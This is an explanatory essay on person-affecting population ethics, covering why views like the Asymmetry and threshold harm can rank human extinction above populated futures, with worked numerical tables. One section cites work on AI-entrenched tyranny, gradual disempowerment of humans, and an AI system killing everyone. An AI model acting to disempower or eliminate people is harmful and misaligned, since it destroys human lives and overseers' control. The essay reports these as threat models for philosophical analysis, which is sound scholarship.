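# Person-affecting rankings that can prefer human extinction to a populated but degraded AI future

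## What is being compared, and why the ranking looks perverse

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who comes to exist, how many people there are and how well their lives go. Human extinction is one of its standard test cases. Some moral theories conflict with most people's assumption that a future with nobody in it would be among the worst that could befall humanity, because they hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists in it. In an empty future, present people live out their lives and nobody comes after them, so there are no later people to suffer or go without. Almost any populated future includes some people who do. A theory that counts only the people for whom an outcome is bad can therefore rank the empty future above a future of oppressed or suffering people, and sometimes above one in which nearly everybody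 flourishes.

The premise is an ordinary one, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit expressed as "what is bad must be bad for someone". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* builds its discussion around this phrase. Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) set much of the field's agenda, concluded that the right theory of population would not take this form. Other philosophers have kept the premise and tried to accept its consequences.

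### Welfare and victims

To compare outcomes, philosophers assign each person a level of lifetime welfare, a number for how well the person's whole life goes for them. The number is above zero for a life worth living, meaning one whose goods outweigh its bads for the person living it, and below zero for a miserable life. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) note in *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, that a life at exactly zero may contain nothing good or bad, or equal amounts of both. The numbers are stipulated, since nobody can measure lifetime welfare that precisely.

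Some philosophers deny that anyone can compare a life with no life at all, so a negative number need not mean "worse than never having existed". Bader, in *The asymmetry*, proposes a test that avoids this comparison by comparing a life only with shorter versions of itself. His model is a life that keeps getting worse, so that at any moment the life so far is worth less than it was at some earlier moment. Such a life is better the shorter it is, and any life on the same level as one of these is also "worth not living".

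Impersonal views rank outcomes by the welfare in them, no matter whose it is. The simplest is the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On the total view, creating a person at +5 improves the world as much as raising an existing person from +3 to +8. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Victim-based theories are person-affecting views that count only the harms, losses or complaints of people who exist in the outcome being judged.

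If existence and non-existence cannot be compared, a strict person-affecting view implies that a life of torture is not worse for its owner than never having lived, so creating it makes nothing worse. Few philosophers accept that. Chappell and colleagues describe the usual fix, which counts an outcome as worse if it is bad for someone living in it, even when no alternative would have been better for that person. But by the same standard a happy life is good for the person who lives it, and a theory that counted both could end up coinciding with the total view. Many defenders therefore count only the bad lives. The resulting view, called the Asymmetry, is that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse, while adding a happy life does not make it better. The part about happy lives is also known as neutrality, which holds that adding people with lives worth living makes an outcome neither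 better nor worse.

Critics call the Asymmetry arbitrary. The philosopher Melinda Roberts answers, in a view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person's loss matters morally only in a future where that person exists. She grants that a happy child who is never conceived loses something, but this loss carries no moral weight because the child never exists. A miserable child's loss counts in full because the child exists to bear it. This distinction is principled, but it creates the puzzle. If humanity goes extinct, the people who would have lived later never exist, so none of their lost happiness counts.

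### Rankings and choices

Greaves, in *Population axiology* (2017), uses "axiology" for an ordering of outcomes from better to worse, and distinguishes it from an account of what people ought to do. Someone can rank an outcome best and still hold that nobody may bring it about, for instance because doing so would violate rights, or that nobody has a duty to bring it about. Greaves argues that any plausible moral theory still needs an axiology, because these limits cannot be so severe that the goodness of outcomes never matters. A ranking that puts extinction first therefore doesn't by itself make it permissible to cause extinction, but it does provide a reason in favour of doing so.

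Other writers state person-affecting views as claims about choices. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* defines them as views on which people may, but need not, create those who would enjoy good lives, all else being equal. Bader formulates the Asymmetry in terms of reasons. He holds that a life's being worth living is no reason to create it, but a life's being worth not living is a reason not to. On his account, adding a person, happy or miserable, never makes the outcome better or worse, and the reason against creating miserable people comes from a consistency requirement on action. He can therefore find reason to avoid a future of misery without ranking an empty future above it. Anyone who argues that a person-affecting view "prefers extinction" has to establish whether the view ranks outcomes or only makes claims about choices.

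Both kinds run into the non-identity problem, which philosophers widely recognised by the 1980s. Who comes into existence depends on which sperm fertilises which egg, and even a split-second delay very probably changes that. Large decisions about energy or technology affect when and with whom people conceive children, and therefore who exists later. In one of Parfit's cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, a community uses up its natural resources. For about two centuries people are slightly better off than they would have been under conservation, and then the quality of life falls much lower. Yet the people living after the fall would very probably never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are worth living, they cannot say that the choice made them worse off, and on a person-affecting view it seems to follow that the choice was not wrong and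 made nothing worse. A few philosophers accept this conclusion, but most find it incredible. Some who want to keep the person-affecting idea turn to threshold harm, on which a person is harmed by falling below a fixed standard, such as freedom or a decent life, whatever the alternative would have been. Oppression also raises the non-identity problem, because some people would never have existed if a tyranny had not led their parents to meet.

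### Dying out, and nobody afterwards

"Extinction" can mean the process of going extinct or the condition of being extinct. The process happens to living people, and its harms are their early deaths, pain and distress. The condition begins once nobody is left. A war or an AI system that killed everyone would cut short more than eight billion lives. If everyone instead chose to have no children, nobody would die early, though the last generation might grow old without help and despair that humanity was ending.

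Person-affecting views give full weight to the harms of going extinct. As Chappell and colleagues point out, their defenders therefore still have a reason to reduce extinction risks, because those risks threaten people alive today. Philosophers disagree about whether being extinct adds a further loss, makes no difference or is an improvement.

### Five options

A small example isolates that disagreement. Present people have a welfare of +8 in every option, after counting any sorrow they feel about the future. The options differ only in who comes later, either a hundred people or nobody. The table gives each option's value on the total view and on the simplest form of the Asymmetry, where happy lives count for nothing and miserable lives count in full. It leaves out present people's welfare because that is the same in every option.

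| Option | Later people | Total view | Simplest Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | 0 | 0 |
| Free | 100 at +8 | 800 | 0 |
| Mixed | 99 at +8, one at −8 | 784 | −8 |
| Oppressed | 100 at +2 | 200 | 0 |
| Miserable | 100 at −4 | −400 | −400 |

The total view ranks Free first, then Mixed, Oppressed, Empty and Miserable. So even the theory that gives the most weight to future happiness ranks extinction above a future of lives not worth living, and that verdict is not a particular objection to victim-based theories. The dispute is over how to rank Mixed and Oppressed.

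The simplest Asymmetry scores Mixed at −8, because it counts the one life at −8 and gives no weight to the other 99 lives, which are worth 792 in total. It therefore ranks Empty above Mixed. Adding more happy people would not change this ranking. With 999,999 people at +8 and one at −8, the total view gives 7,999,984 and the simplest Asymmetry still gives −8. Chappell and colleagues present nearly the same case, adapted from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation. In their version, a very rare disease leaves a few people with lives not worth living, everyone else has an excellent life, and the alternative is a world with no people. They call the preference for the empty world perverse because, in their view, flourishing lives are the most obvious thing that could make a universe good.

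That is a strong appeal to intuition, but it doesn't answer the victim-based theorist's question of who could complain. The person at −8 can complain about Mixed, but nobody can complain about Empty, because the present people are as well off as in any other option and the 99 never exist. The disagreement is over whether good lives can make up for a bad life that somebody else has to live. Someone who thinks they can't will see nothing perverse in the result.

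Oppressed is harder to place. All hundred people have lives worth living, so on the simplest Asymmetry none of them is a victim, and Oppressed ranks level with Empty. It also ranks level with Free, which looks like a mistake, and Chappell and colleagues use a similar pair of worlds to argue that it is one. To rank Oppressed below Empty, a theory needs a broader definition of a victim, such as a person who falls short of the best life open to them or who lives below a threshold of freedom. Whether the first definition applies depends on whether the hundred people in Oppressed are the same individuals as the hundred in Free, which the numbers don't show. The total view gives the same sums either way.

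Some impersonal views also rank Empty above Mixed and Oppressed. Suppose there are a hundred present people. On the average view, which ranks outcomes by average welfare alone, Empty and Free both score 8, Mixed scores 7.92 and Oppressed scores 5. Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up, so a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds that amount. Any critical level above 2 puts Oppressed below Empty, and any level above 7.84 also puts Mixed below Empty. But only a victim-based theory bases the ranking on what somebody suffers. An average view would rank Empty above an outcome with a hundred later people at +7, none of whom has anything to complain of.

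The ranking also depends heavily on the stipulation that present people keep their +8. If Empty came about through a massacre that cut a hundred present lives from +8 to +3, existing people would lose 500 units in total, compared with the 8 units below zero in Mixed. A theorist who adds up harms and ranks a quiet extinction above Mixed would rank this violent one far below it.

### Which AI futures the options stand for

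The later people's welfare could have any cause, but recent writing on advanced AI gives concrete examples. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from two outcomes that people could survive, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. It defines disempowerment as the lasting loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's course and any realistic means of regaining it, and says this could coexist with material prosperity. These scenarios are conditional, and the paper assigns them no probability. For this ranking, a degraded future is any populated future whose people are oppressed, deprived or suffering, whether or not their lives are worth living.

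One candidate is a tyranny that AI keeps in place. Totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades. *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists internal resistance, war and the death of the dictator as the usual causes of their fall. AI might remove some of these causes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that a regime could use automated surveillance and lie detection, and could make AI supporters permanently loyal, whereas human supporters may waver. A world government with these tools would have no rival states and might last for an extremely long time.

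80,000 Hours does not consider permanent totalitarianism the most likely outcome, and Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that surveillance alone does not make people obey, because autocrats still depend on enforcers who can shirk or defect. This objection is strong while the enforcers are human, but it weakens if machines take over coercion as well as surveillance. Oppressed models such a regime if its subjects' lives remain worth living, and Miserable models it if terror or deprivation pushes their welfare below zero.

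People could become dependent and unfree without a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people fairly well partly because they need human labour and cooperation. As AI replaces both, these institutions need people less, and people lose influence over them. The paper calls this relative disempowerment when people stay well off in absolute terms but their influence shrinks, and absolute disempowerment when they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

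Absolute disempowerment could mean anything from Oppressed to Miserable, and Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction. Relative disempowerment fits Oppressed only if self-government is itself a large part of a good life, so that prosperous people without power have a welfare level of +2. If comfort is all that makes a life go well, they might be at +8, and their future would be a case of Free. Someone who doubts that self-government matters so much to welfare, but still finds this future degraded, has to say that loss of freedom harms people in a way that is not reflected in their welfare level.

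Miserable also stands for mass suffering and, at the extreme, an s-risk, which is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Chappell and colleagues observe that on strict versions of the Asymmetry, extinction may be of little concern, while a dystopia full of miserable lives should be averted almost no matter what that takes.

Mixed could come about without a catastrophe. Even if AI served people well and billions thrived, some people would very likely have lives not worth living, because of an illness nobody could cure or cruelty nobody stopped. A theory that ranks Empty above Mixed therefore ranks extinction above almost every good future humanity could realistically expect.

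## 1967 to 2004: how ignoring happy lives came to favour extinction

Utilitarianism is the theory that people ought to promote happiness. A standard objection is that it would oblige everyone to have as many children as possible, so long as the children's happiness exceeded their misery. In *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, which philosophers often treat as the start of modern population ethics, the philosopher Jan Narveson (1967) tried to show that utilitarianism creates no such obligation. He gave no weight to the happiness that new people would enjoy, and within a few years another writer used that position to argue for having no children at all.

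### No duty to create happy people

Narveson takes the old slogan "the greatest happiness of the greatest number" to mean that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. On this reading, the slogan sets no target for how many people there should be. He argues that a utilitarian's duties arise only from the effects of actions on other people, so for any duty, it must be possible to say whose happiness is at stake. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, there is no child who misses out. If they have the child, the child may be happy but is not *happier* for being born, because the child has no earlier or alternative condition to compare. Narveson later summed this up by saying that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, not to making happy people.

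Narveson illustrates the mistake he sees in the objection with a story about an imaginary kingdom, Fervia. Its king announces that the Fervians' general happiness is about to rise because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join them. Average happiness does rise, but no existing Fervian is any happier. Narveson thinks it is the same mistake to claim that a happy baby increases the general happiness.

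Narveson applies the point to whole universes. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had admitted to preferring a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy beings. Narveson calls this a matter of taste. He argues that a duty to keep promises does not imply a duty to make as many as possible, and that likewise nobody has a duty to create people in order to have duties towards them. At the end of the paper, he concludes that a universe with people in it would not be morally better than one without, at least on utilitarian grounds, so there is no duty to continue the species for its own sake.

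Narveson doesn't claim that the empty universe would be better. He allows that new people affect those already alive, and he accepts one possible duty to have children, in the rare case where the existing population would suffer if it did not grow.

He did think it wrong to have a child who would foreseeably be miserable, such as one certain to inherit a painful lifelong disease. He admits that this looks odd beside the rest of his argument, since if being born cannot make a child happier, it cannot make a child more miserable either. He answers that the duty to relieve suffering is a duty to help each person if that person is suffering, so someone breaks it only if there is a sufferer whom they fail to help. A childless couple cannot break it with respect to their children, since they have none. A couple whose child suffers incurably do break it, and could have avoided this by not having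 the child. A duty to make people happy has the same structure, so the childless couple don't break that one either.

On this account, people can break a duty to someone only if that person exists, but they can comply with it even if no such person exists. Creating people can therefore lead to violations, which creating nobody always avoids. Narveson recognises that if there were a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, parents would violate it by having any child whose life they knew would fall short of perfect happiness, and he asks how many children there are for whom they could not foresee this. He avoids this conclusion by denying that utilitarians have so demanding a duty, although eight pages earlier he had stated the classical view as "everyone should be as happy as possible".

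### Vetter's table

In 1968 Timothy Sprigge called it absurd to conclude that having children is almost bound to be wrong, and said he saw nothing odd in favouring a larger number of happy people. The German academic Hermann Vetter replied in 1969 that an ethical theory can be acceptable even if it does not permit having children. Knutsson (2024), a Swedish philosopher who agrees with Vetter, quotes both.

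In *Utilitarianism and new generations*, Vetter (1971) accepted Narveson's claims that there is no duty to have a child who would certainly be happy and that there is a duty not to have one who would foreseeably be unhappy. Narveson had inferred that people may do as they like in ordinary cases, where nobody can foresee misery. Vetter used a table of the possible outcomes to argue that this doesn't follow.

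| Choice | The child would be more or less happy | The child would be more or less unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty violated |
| Do not have the child | No duty fulfilled or violated | Duty fulfilled |

If the child would be happy, having it and not having it are morally equal, but if the child would be unhappy, not having it is better. Not having the child is therefore never worse and sometimes better, which decision theorists call dominance. Parents can never be certain that their child won't be unhappy, so Vetter concluded that it is always morally preferable not to have one.

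The size of the risk doesn't affect which choice the dominance argument favours. Suppose a child has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a life at −8 and otherwise a life at +8. If happiness counts for nothing, the expected value of having the child is −0.00008, so not having the child comes out ahead. If happiness counts in full, the expected value is +7.99984. The argument therefore depends on giving a happy life no value in the top left cell. Anyone who thinks a happy life is a reason to create it will enter a positive value there and will then have to weigh the odds.

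Narveson could reply that the duty he describes concerns misery that parents can foresee, not a remote chance of it. People constantly impose small risks on one another, for instance by driving. But they usually justify those risks by the benefits, often including benefits to the people at risk, and on Narveson's premises a child's future happiness cannot justify creating the child. That leaves the interests of other people, above all the parents. Vetter considered these in his 1969 paper and still recommended against having children. This is the weaker part of his case, because most parents want their children very much, and that wish could easily outweigh the slight reason to refrain that a one-in-100,000 risk gives them.

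Vetter then extended his conclusion from single children to humanity. He wrote that the existence of mankind has no value in itself and that its end would extinguish all suffering, which no other human effort could achieve. (Knutsson observes that Vetter seems to have forgotten about animals.) Vetter therefore considered an empty universe better than a populated one, which went further than Narveson's view that it was no worse.

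### The miserable few

R. I. Sikora started from much the same reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion in *Is it Wrong to Prevent the Existence of Future Generations?*, a 1978 essay in a volume he edited with Brian Barry. McMahan (1981) sets out the argument in *Problems of Population Theory*, a long review of that volume. Any large group of new people will almost certainly include some whose lives are wretched, and their misery counts against creating the group. If the happiness of the others does not count in favour of creating it, then creating any large group is wrong, other things being equal. Sikora thought this absurd and concluded that creating happy people must have positive value.

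Vetter's case is stronger for a large population than for one child, because most of the uncertainty disappears. A couple can seldom foresee that their own child will be miserable, but a whole generation can foresee that at least one of its descendants will be. If each person independently has a 1 in 100,000 risk of a miserable life, the chance that none of a million people will have one is about 1 in 22,000. A generation that has children can therefore be practically certain that someone will suffer whose suffering it could have prevented, which for Narveson amounts to breaking a duty.

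McMahan objects that other things are rarely equal. Would-be parents want children and may have a right to them, and either consideration could outweigh the misery of a few. A proper test of Sikora's argument has to involve existing people who gain nothing on balance from the new group. McMahan doubts that everyone's intuitions would then favour Sikora, though his own do. He finds it implausible that creating a large and mostly happy group would be wrong when the effects on existing people balance out.

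McMahan also constructed two versions of the argument that need only one child. In the first, any life will contain some unhappiness, which counts against creating it, so having any child is wrong, other things being equal, unless the happiness in that life can cancel the unhappiness. In the second, any child might have a life not worth living, so having a child is again wrong unless the much greater chance of a good life can offset that risk. The second version is Vetter's argument, except that McMahan treats its conclusion as a reason to reject a premise. In both cases he infers that if happiness can offset misery, it must also count in favour of creating the child.

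Sikora's essay contains another extinction case, in which all the new people would be happy. After a nuclear war, a few sterile survivors have lives barely worth living. They could sacrifice some of their own welfare to raise a large number of test-tube babies, who would live quite happily. A theory that ignores the happiness of possible people cannot require this sacrifice, even though humanity will otherwise die out. McMahan finds that tolerable, since the sacrifice would make the survivors' own lives not worth living and the theory still permits it. The argument from the miserable few is more damaging, because there the theory implies that something is wrong with continuing even when it requires no sacrifice from existing people.

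### Naming the Asymmetry

The same review gave the Asymmetry its name. As McMahan stated it, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason against creating them, but the fact that it would be worth living is no reason to create them, or only a relatively weak one. He thought both claims were part of common sense as well as of Narveson's view.

McMahan did not think Narveson could explain both halves of the Asymmetry. Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, had already classed Narveson's principle as "person-affecting", and McMahan distinguished two versions of that idea. On the narrow version, an act is worse only if someone who actually exists, now or later, has grounds to complain about it. If existence can harm or benefit a person, this version implies the Asymmetry, because happy people who are never created do not exist to complain.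 But to adopt it, Narveson would have to give up his claim that being conceived can neither harm nor benefit anyone.

On the broad version, an act is worse for people if some other act would have been better for people, including people who would exist only if that other act were performed. An act can therefore be worse for people even if no one who exists has a complaint. McMahan argues that if existence benefits people by the whole of their lifetime welfare, the broad version ranks outcomes just as the total view does. Sikora's group of new people is therefore no problem for it, but it brings back the reason to create happy people that Narveson wanted to avoid. The narrow version avoids that reason but is vulnerable to Sikora's argument.

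### Holtug's last generation

In *Person-affecting Moralities* (2004), Nils Holtug restated the Asymmetry in terms of the value of outcomes instead of reasons. Knutsson (2015) quotes Holtug's objection to this version, which Holtug calls the Problem of Extinction. The last few inhabitants of Earth can either repopulate it or end the human race by having no children. They will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate, billions of new people will exist, and a few, say one in every 100,000, will be miserable. The restated Asymmetry implies that ending the human race would be the better outcome, which Holtug finds counterintuitive, "to say the least".

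The last people are equally happy either way, so nobody can appeal to the frustrated wishes of would-be parents, as McMahan did, or to Narveson's exception for a population that would suffer unless it grew. These last people also die out by not having children, so nobody's life is cut short, unlike in R. N. Smart's 1958 case of a ruler who could destroy the world painlessly. Holtug compares the outcomes only by their welfare and sets aside any value in the survival of the species or its culture, though critics such as Christopher Meacham doubt that readers can do the same in their intuitions.

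We can write the argument as a series of premises and test it on two of the options described earlier. In Empty, nobody comes after the present people. In Mixed, 99 people at +8 and one at −8 come after them.

1. Present people are equally well off in both outcomes. (They are at +8 in Empty and in Mixed.)
2. The populated outcome contains at least one later person whose life is not worth living. (In Mixed, this is the person at −8.)
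3. Adding a life not worth living makes an outcome worse in one way.
4. Adding lives worth living does not make an outcome better in any way. (The 99 happy lives in Mixed, worth 792 in total, provide no improvement.)
5. The outcomes differ in no other way that matters.
6. So the populated outcome is worse than the empty one in one way and better in none. (This follows from 1 to 5.)
7. **The marked step:** an outcome that is worse in one way and better in none is worse overall.
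8. So Empty is better than Mixed.

Premises 3 and 4 are the two halves of the Asymmetry. Few people will give up premise 3. Sikora's conclusion amounts to rejecting premise 4. Vetter was content with a view of humanity's end that is close to line 8.

Premise 7 rests on an easily missed assumption that adding 99 happy lives to −8 is the same as adding zero. Premise 4 is only that these lives bring no improvement, which leaves open whether they could still offset something bad. In *Do not go gentle*, Mogensen (2021) points out that Holtug relies here on the Decomposition Principle, which holds that a bad change plus a neutral change must add up to a bad change. Mogensen argues that defenders of the Asymmetry have independent grounds to reject this principle.

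### A good future is enough

Premise 2 requires only one bad life, and even very good futures will contain one. None of the premises requires war, tyranny or general misery. Suppose the last generation has ten billion descendants and Holtug's rate holds, so that 100,000 of them are at −8 and the rest are at +8. This future is worth almost 80 billion units on the total view, but −800,000 on the simplest form of the Asymmetry.

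If the rate of misery stays the same, a longer or more populous future scores lower. Progress helps only if the rate falls faster than the population grows. With three times as many people and half the rate of misery, the score drops to −1,200,000, even though almost everyone flourishes and each person is less likely to be miserable. Medicine and better government are also unlikely to make premise 2 false. Even if each person's risk of a miserable life fell to one in a billion, the chance that none of ten billion people would have such a life would be about 1 in 22,000.

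A dystopia would weaken the objection, since the total view also ranks Empty above Miserable. Sikora and Holtug needed a future that nearly everyone would welcome, because the two theories disagree only about such futures.

The premises also don't imply that extinction is better than Oppressed, because premise 2 is false there. A philosopher who accepts all the premises would rank extinction above a flourishing world with one miserable inhabitant, but they provide no reason to rank it above a world of slaves who are glad to be alive.

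## From 1982: oppressed people whose lives are still worth living

On the simplest form of the Asymmetry, nobody with a life worth living is a victim. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), described a case that makes this hard to accept. A couple raise $50,000 for a yacht by agreeing to produce a child who will be another man's slave. They know they cannot back out once they sign the contract. In Kazez's retelling in *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010), the master turns out to be fairly enlightened. The child grows up with a life worth living, would insist on this if asked, and doesn't wish he had never existed.

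Nearly everyone thinks the couple acted appallingly. But they haven't made the child worse off, because without the contract they would not have had him, and this challenges the natural explanation that they wronged him. Kavka took such cases as evidence that principles about what we owe to individuals fail when we create people. He proposed extending Kant's rule against treating people merely as means to also forbid creating them merely as means.

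That rule is a clearer objection to the sale than to the slavery itself. Enslaved people have had children whom they expected to be slaves, and few of us would say that these parents acted like Kavka's couple, though their children's prospects were often worse. Some of our revulsion at the couple must therefore come from their motive. Most parents in an oppressed future would have children for ordinary reasons, so a theory that judges that future as a whole has to explain what is wrong with the slave's condition itself.

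### A right the child can never enjoy

James Woodward argued in 1986 that people can violate someone's rights without making that person worse off. In one of his examples, a prisoner's time in a Nazi concentration camp deepens his understanding so much that his life goes better overall than it would have in freedom. The Nazis still violated his rights, and Woodward thought their conduct would have been impermissible even if they had imprisoned him for his own good. *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (Harman 2004) develops this example further. Woodward took the same view of policies that will poison people in the distant future. Those people may owe their existence to the policy, but they will have a right not to be knowingly poisoned.

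Some philosophers object that people who don't exist yet cannot have rights. *Intergenerational Justice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard answer that future people will have rights once they exist, and that our actions can already affect the interests those rights protect. Someone who hides a bomb with a ten-year timer under a school violates the rights of the five-year-olds it kills, even though they were conceived after the timer started. This answer doesn't require a right to be brought into existence, so a couple who have no children violate nobody's rights.

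*Wrongful Life* (Archard, 2004) gives a more direct argument. Denying a child something she has a right to violates that right, and so does knowingly and avoidably putting her in a situation where she cannot enjoy it. Anyone who creates a child knowing that she will never be able to enjoy the right puts her in such a situation, and so violates her right. If everyone has a right to freedom, the argument applies to Kavka's couple, and it seems to apply equally to every parent in Oppressed, the future in which a hundred later people live at +2. Those parents could avoid the violation, but only by having no children.

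Woodward's version is more guarded. He claimed the right at least for cases where the policy has no weighty justification and there are alternatives without the same risks. If Empty and Oppressed are the only options, the verdict depends on whether having no descendants counts as an alternative policy and whether avoiding extinction counts as a weighty justification. Harman fairly complains that Woodward builds such conditions into the rights themselves without explaining why people have some rights and lack others. On Woodward's account, nobody has a right against an amputation that saves their life, yet people do have a right against nuclear waste that they could not have existed without.

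### Harm for the sake of a pure benefit

Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) starts from consent. A rescuer who breaks an unconscious woman's arm while pulling her out of danger does nothing wrong, because the broken arm spares her something worse. Shiffrin contrasts this with a rich man who cannot contact the people of a neighbouring island and drops gold cubes, each worth $5 million, from his plane as gifts. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may well be better off overall, but the rich man was wrong to impose the injury, since the islander faced no other harm and had not agreed to the risk. The gold is a pure benefit, meaning one that doesn't remove or prevent any harm.

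Shiffrin argued that existence is a pure benefit, because someone who doesn't exist is in no danger. Every life also brings injury, loss and death, and nobody can consent to these before conception, so parents impose harm without consent for the sake of a pure benefit. According to *The Unthinkable Conclusion* (Häyry, 2024), Shiffrin used this argument mainly to show that "wrongful life" lawsuits, in which people sue over their own creation, should succeed even if the claimant's life is worth living. She did not conclude that nobody should have children, although antinatalists have drawn that conclusion from her premises.

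The argument applies to Free, where the hundred later people live at +8, as well as to Oppressed, since flourishing people also break their arms and die. But it applies much more strongly to Oppressed. Shiffrin holds, roughly, that harms interfere with a person's ability to control her life through her own will, and slavery does that continuously. The argument is weakest in its comparison with the islander, who already had a life, an intact arm and a claim to be left alone when the gold fell. A child has none of these before conception, so it is less clear that creating her intrudes on anything.

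### Falling below a standard

Other philosophers revised the idea of harm. On the non-comparative account, as Gardner (2014) defines it, an event harms someone if and only if it puts her in a state that is bad regardless of what other state she would or could have been in. In Harman's simple version, causing someone pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. Harman unites these harms by comparing each with a fixed point, life in a healthy state of body and mind. A surgeon therefore harms a patient by cutting her open, but may do so because the operation prevents greater harm.

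Harman's main case is a careless policy on radioactive waste, which will cause burns, deformities and early cancers among people who would not exist under a careful policy. Their lives will also contain many benefits, but the careful policy would bring similar benefits to whoever existed instead, without the same harms, so convenience is the only remaining reason to choose the careless policy.

Harman's list covers oppression only where it damages body or mind. Meyer and Roser (2009) offer a broader standard in *Enough for the Future*. They hold that an action harms a person if, as a result, she falls below the level of well-being people ought to have. They think this threshold should be a sufficient level of well-being, which can be far above the point where life stops being worth living.

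People whose lives are above the threshold have no complaint of this kind, even if someone better off could have existed instead. In one of Meyer and Roser's examples, a woman with a disease could take a three-month treatment before conceiving. If she conceives at once, her child will have a slight handicap but a life above the threshold. She may have good reasons to wait, but she doesn't owe it to this child.

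Häyry describes a similar rule, under which it is wrong, other things being equal, to contribute to the frustration of someone's major needs. Creating a person whose life is barely worth living is then wrong unless something outweighs the frustration of those needs, while not creating anyone is never wrong, because people who don't exist have no needs.

### Adding up the shortfalls

None of these philosophers ranks whole futures by totalling threshold harm, but the formula is easy to construct:

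Threshold harm = the sum of max(0, T − w) over everyone who exists in the outcome

Here w is a person's lifetime welfare and T is the threshold. Someone below T adds their shortfall to the total, and someone above T adds nothing. Outcomes with lower totals are better. With T = 5, the present people at +8 add nothing in any of the five options. The table gives the later people's scores and, for comparison, their total on a critical-level view with a critical level of 5.

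| Option | Later people | Shortfall per person | Threshold harm | Critical-level value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | none | none | 0 | 0 |
| Free | 100 at +8 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Mixed | 99 at +8, one at −8 | 0 for 99, 13 for one | 13 | 284 |
| Oppressed | 100 at +2 | 3 | 300 | −300 |
| Miserable | 100 at −4 | 9 | 900 | −900 |

Empty ranks above Oppressed by 300 points, because the formula doesn't count whether the hundred people in Oppressed are glad to be alive, as all of them may be. Oppressed also ranks below Mixed, even though only Mixed contains a life not worth living, because a hundred small shortfalls add up to more than one large one. A larger population at the same level would rank even lower, with a thousand people at +2 scoring 3,000.

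The critical-level view counts the surpluses that the threshold formula leaves out. This changes the verdict on Mixed, where 99 people are above 5, but not on Oppressed, where nobody is. A philosopher who allows good lives to make up for bad ones therefore still needs a separate answer to Oppressed.

The ranking is very sensitive to T. At T = 0, threshold harm gives the same ranking as the simplest Asymmetry. At T = 2, Oppressed contains no harm and ties with Empty. Once T passes about 2.1, Oppressed falls below Mixed, and above 8 even Free ranks below Empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kavka and others for the idea that the threshold for harming someone by creating her is especially low. Creation would then harm a child only if it gave her a drastically reduced lifespan and potential for development. With a threshold that low, creating people in a tolerable tyranny would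 probably not harm them.

A threshold on the welfare scale also fails to count the comfortable subjects of a dictatorship as victims, because their welfare may be +8. Counting them would require a separate threshold for freedom and a way to weigh shortfalls in freedom against shortfalls in welfare.

It also matters whether we count people who fall short or people who have enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "headcount" principle that maximises the number of people who are sufficiently well off. In a fixed population, this is the same as minimising the number who are not, but when the population can vary, the two aims can rank outcomes differently. Free has a hundred later people with enough, Mixed has 99 and Empty has none, so the headcount principle puts Free and Mixed above Empty. Oppressed ties with Empty because no later person has enough in either. Concern for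 people below a threshold therefore doesn't by itself favour extinction, but it does if people below the threshold count against an outcome and people above it count for nothing.

### When the only alternative is nobody

In most of the cases that make threshold harm attractive, the agent has a better alternative. Harman, who takes deafness to be a harm, compares a woman who could avoid having a deaf child by waiting two months with a woman who can only ever have deaf children. Their children are in the same condition, but the first woman has little excuse, while the second could avoid the harm only by not conceiving at all.

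In a later paper, *Harming as Causing Harm* (2009), Harman calls choices about whether to procreate at all the hard non-identity cases. If some other child would enjoy similar benefits, the benefits cannot justify the harm, but this argument is unavailable when there would be no other child. The choice between Empty and Oppressed is hard in this sense. The threshold score of Oppressed is 300 whether or not Free is possible, whereas on theories that tie complaints to a better available future, the people in Oppressed might have no complaint if Free is impossible.

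Harman's 2004 paper discusses such a choice for humanity as a whole. In her example, people several generations from now will start to suffer the harms of the radioactive waste case unless we let humanity die out first. She thinks it is permissible for humanity to continue, because the end of humanity, even considered only as a loss to ourselves and the last generation, is serious enough to justify creating people who will suffer.

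That justification doesn't apply to the five options, since present people fare equally well in all of them. Harman could still appeal to the benefits in the new people's lives, because she rejects the half of the Asymmetry about happy lives and holds that such benefits are a reason to create a person. But she thinks reasons against harm are much harder to outweigh than reasons to benefit. The two grounds she gives for creating people who will suffer harm are that the alternative is tragic, or that the harms are fairly minor and every child would suffer something similar. Neither clearly covers lifelong slavery when dying out would leave present people no worse off.

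### Who can complain, and about what

The most obvious complaint of the people in Oppressed is against whoever oppresses them. They want better treatment, which is different from wanting never to have lived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction, noting that a person can be worse off than she ought to be even if never existing would not have been better for her. Meyer and Roser, among others, reject any comparison between a life and never existing.

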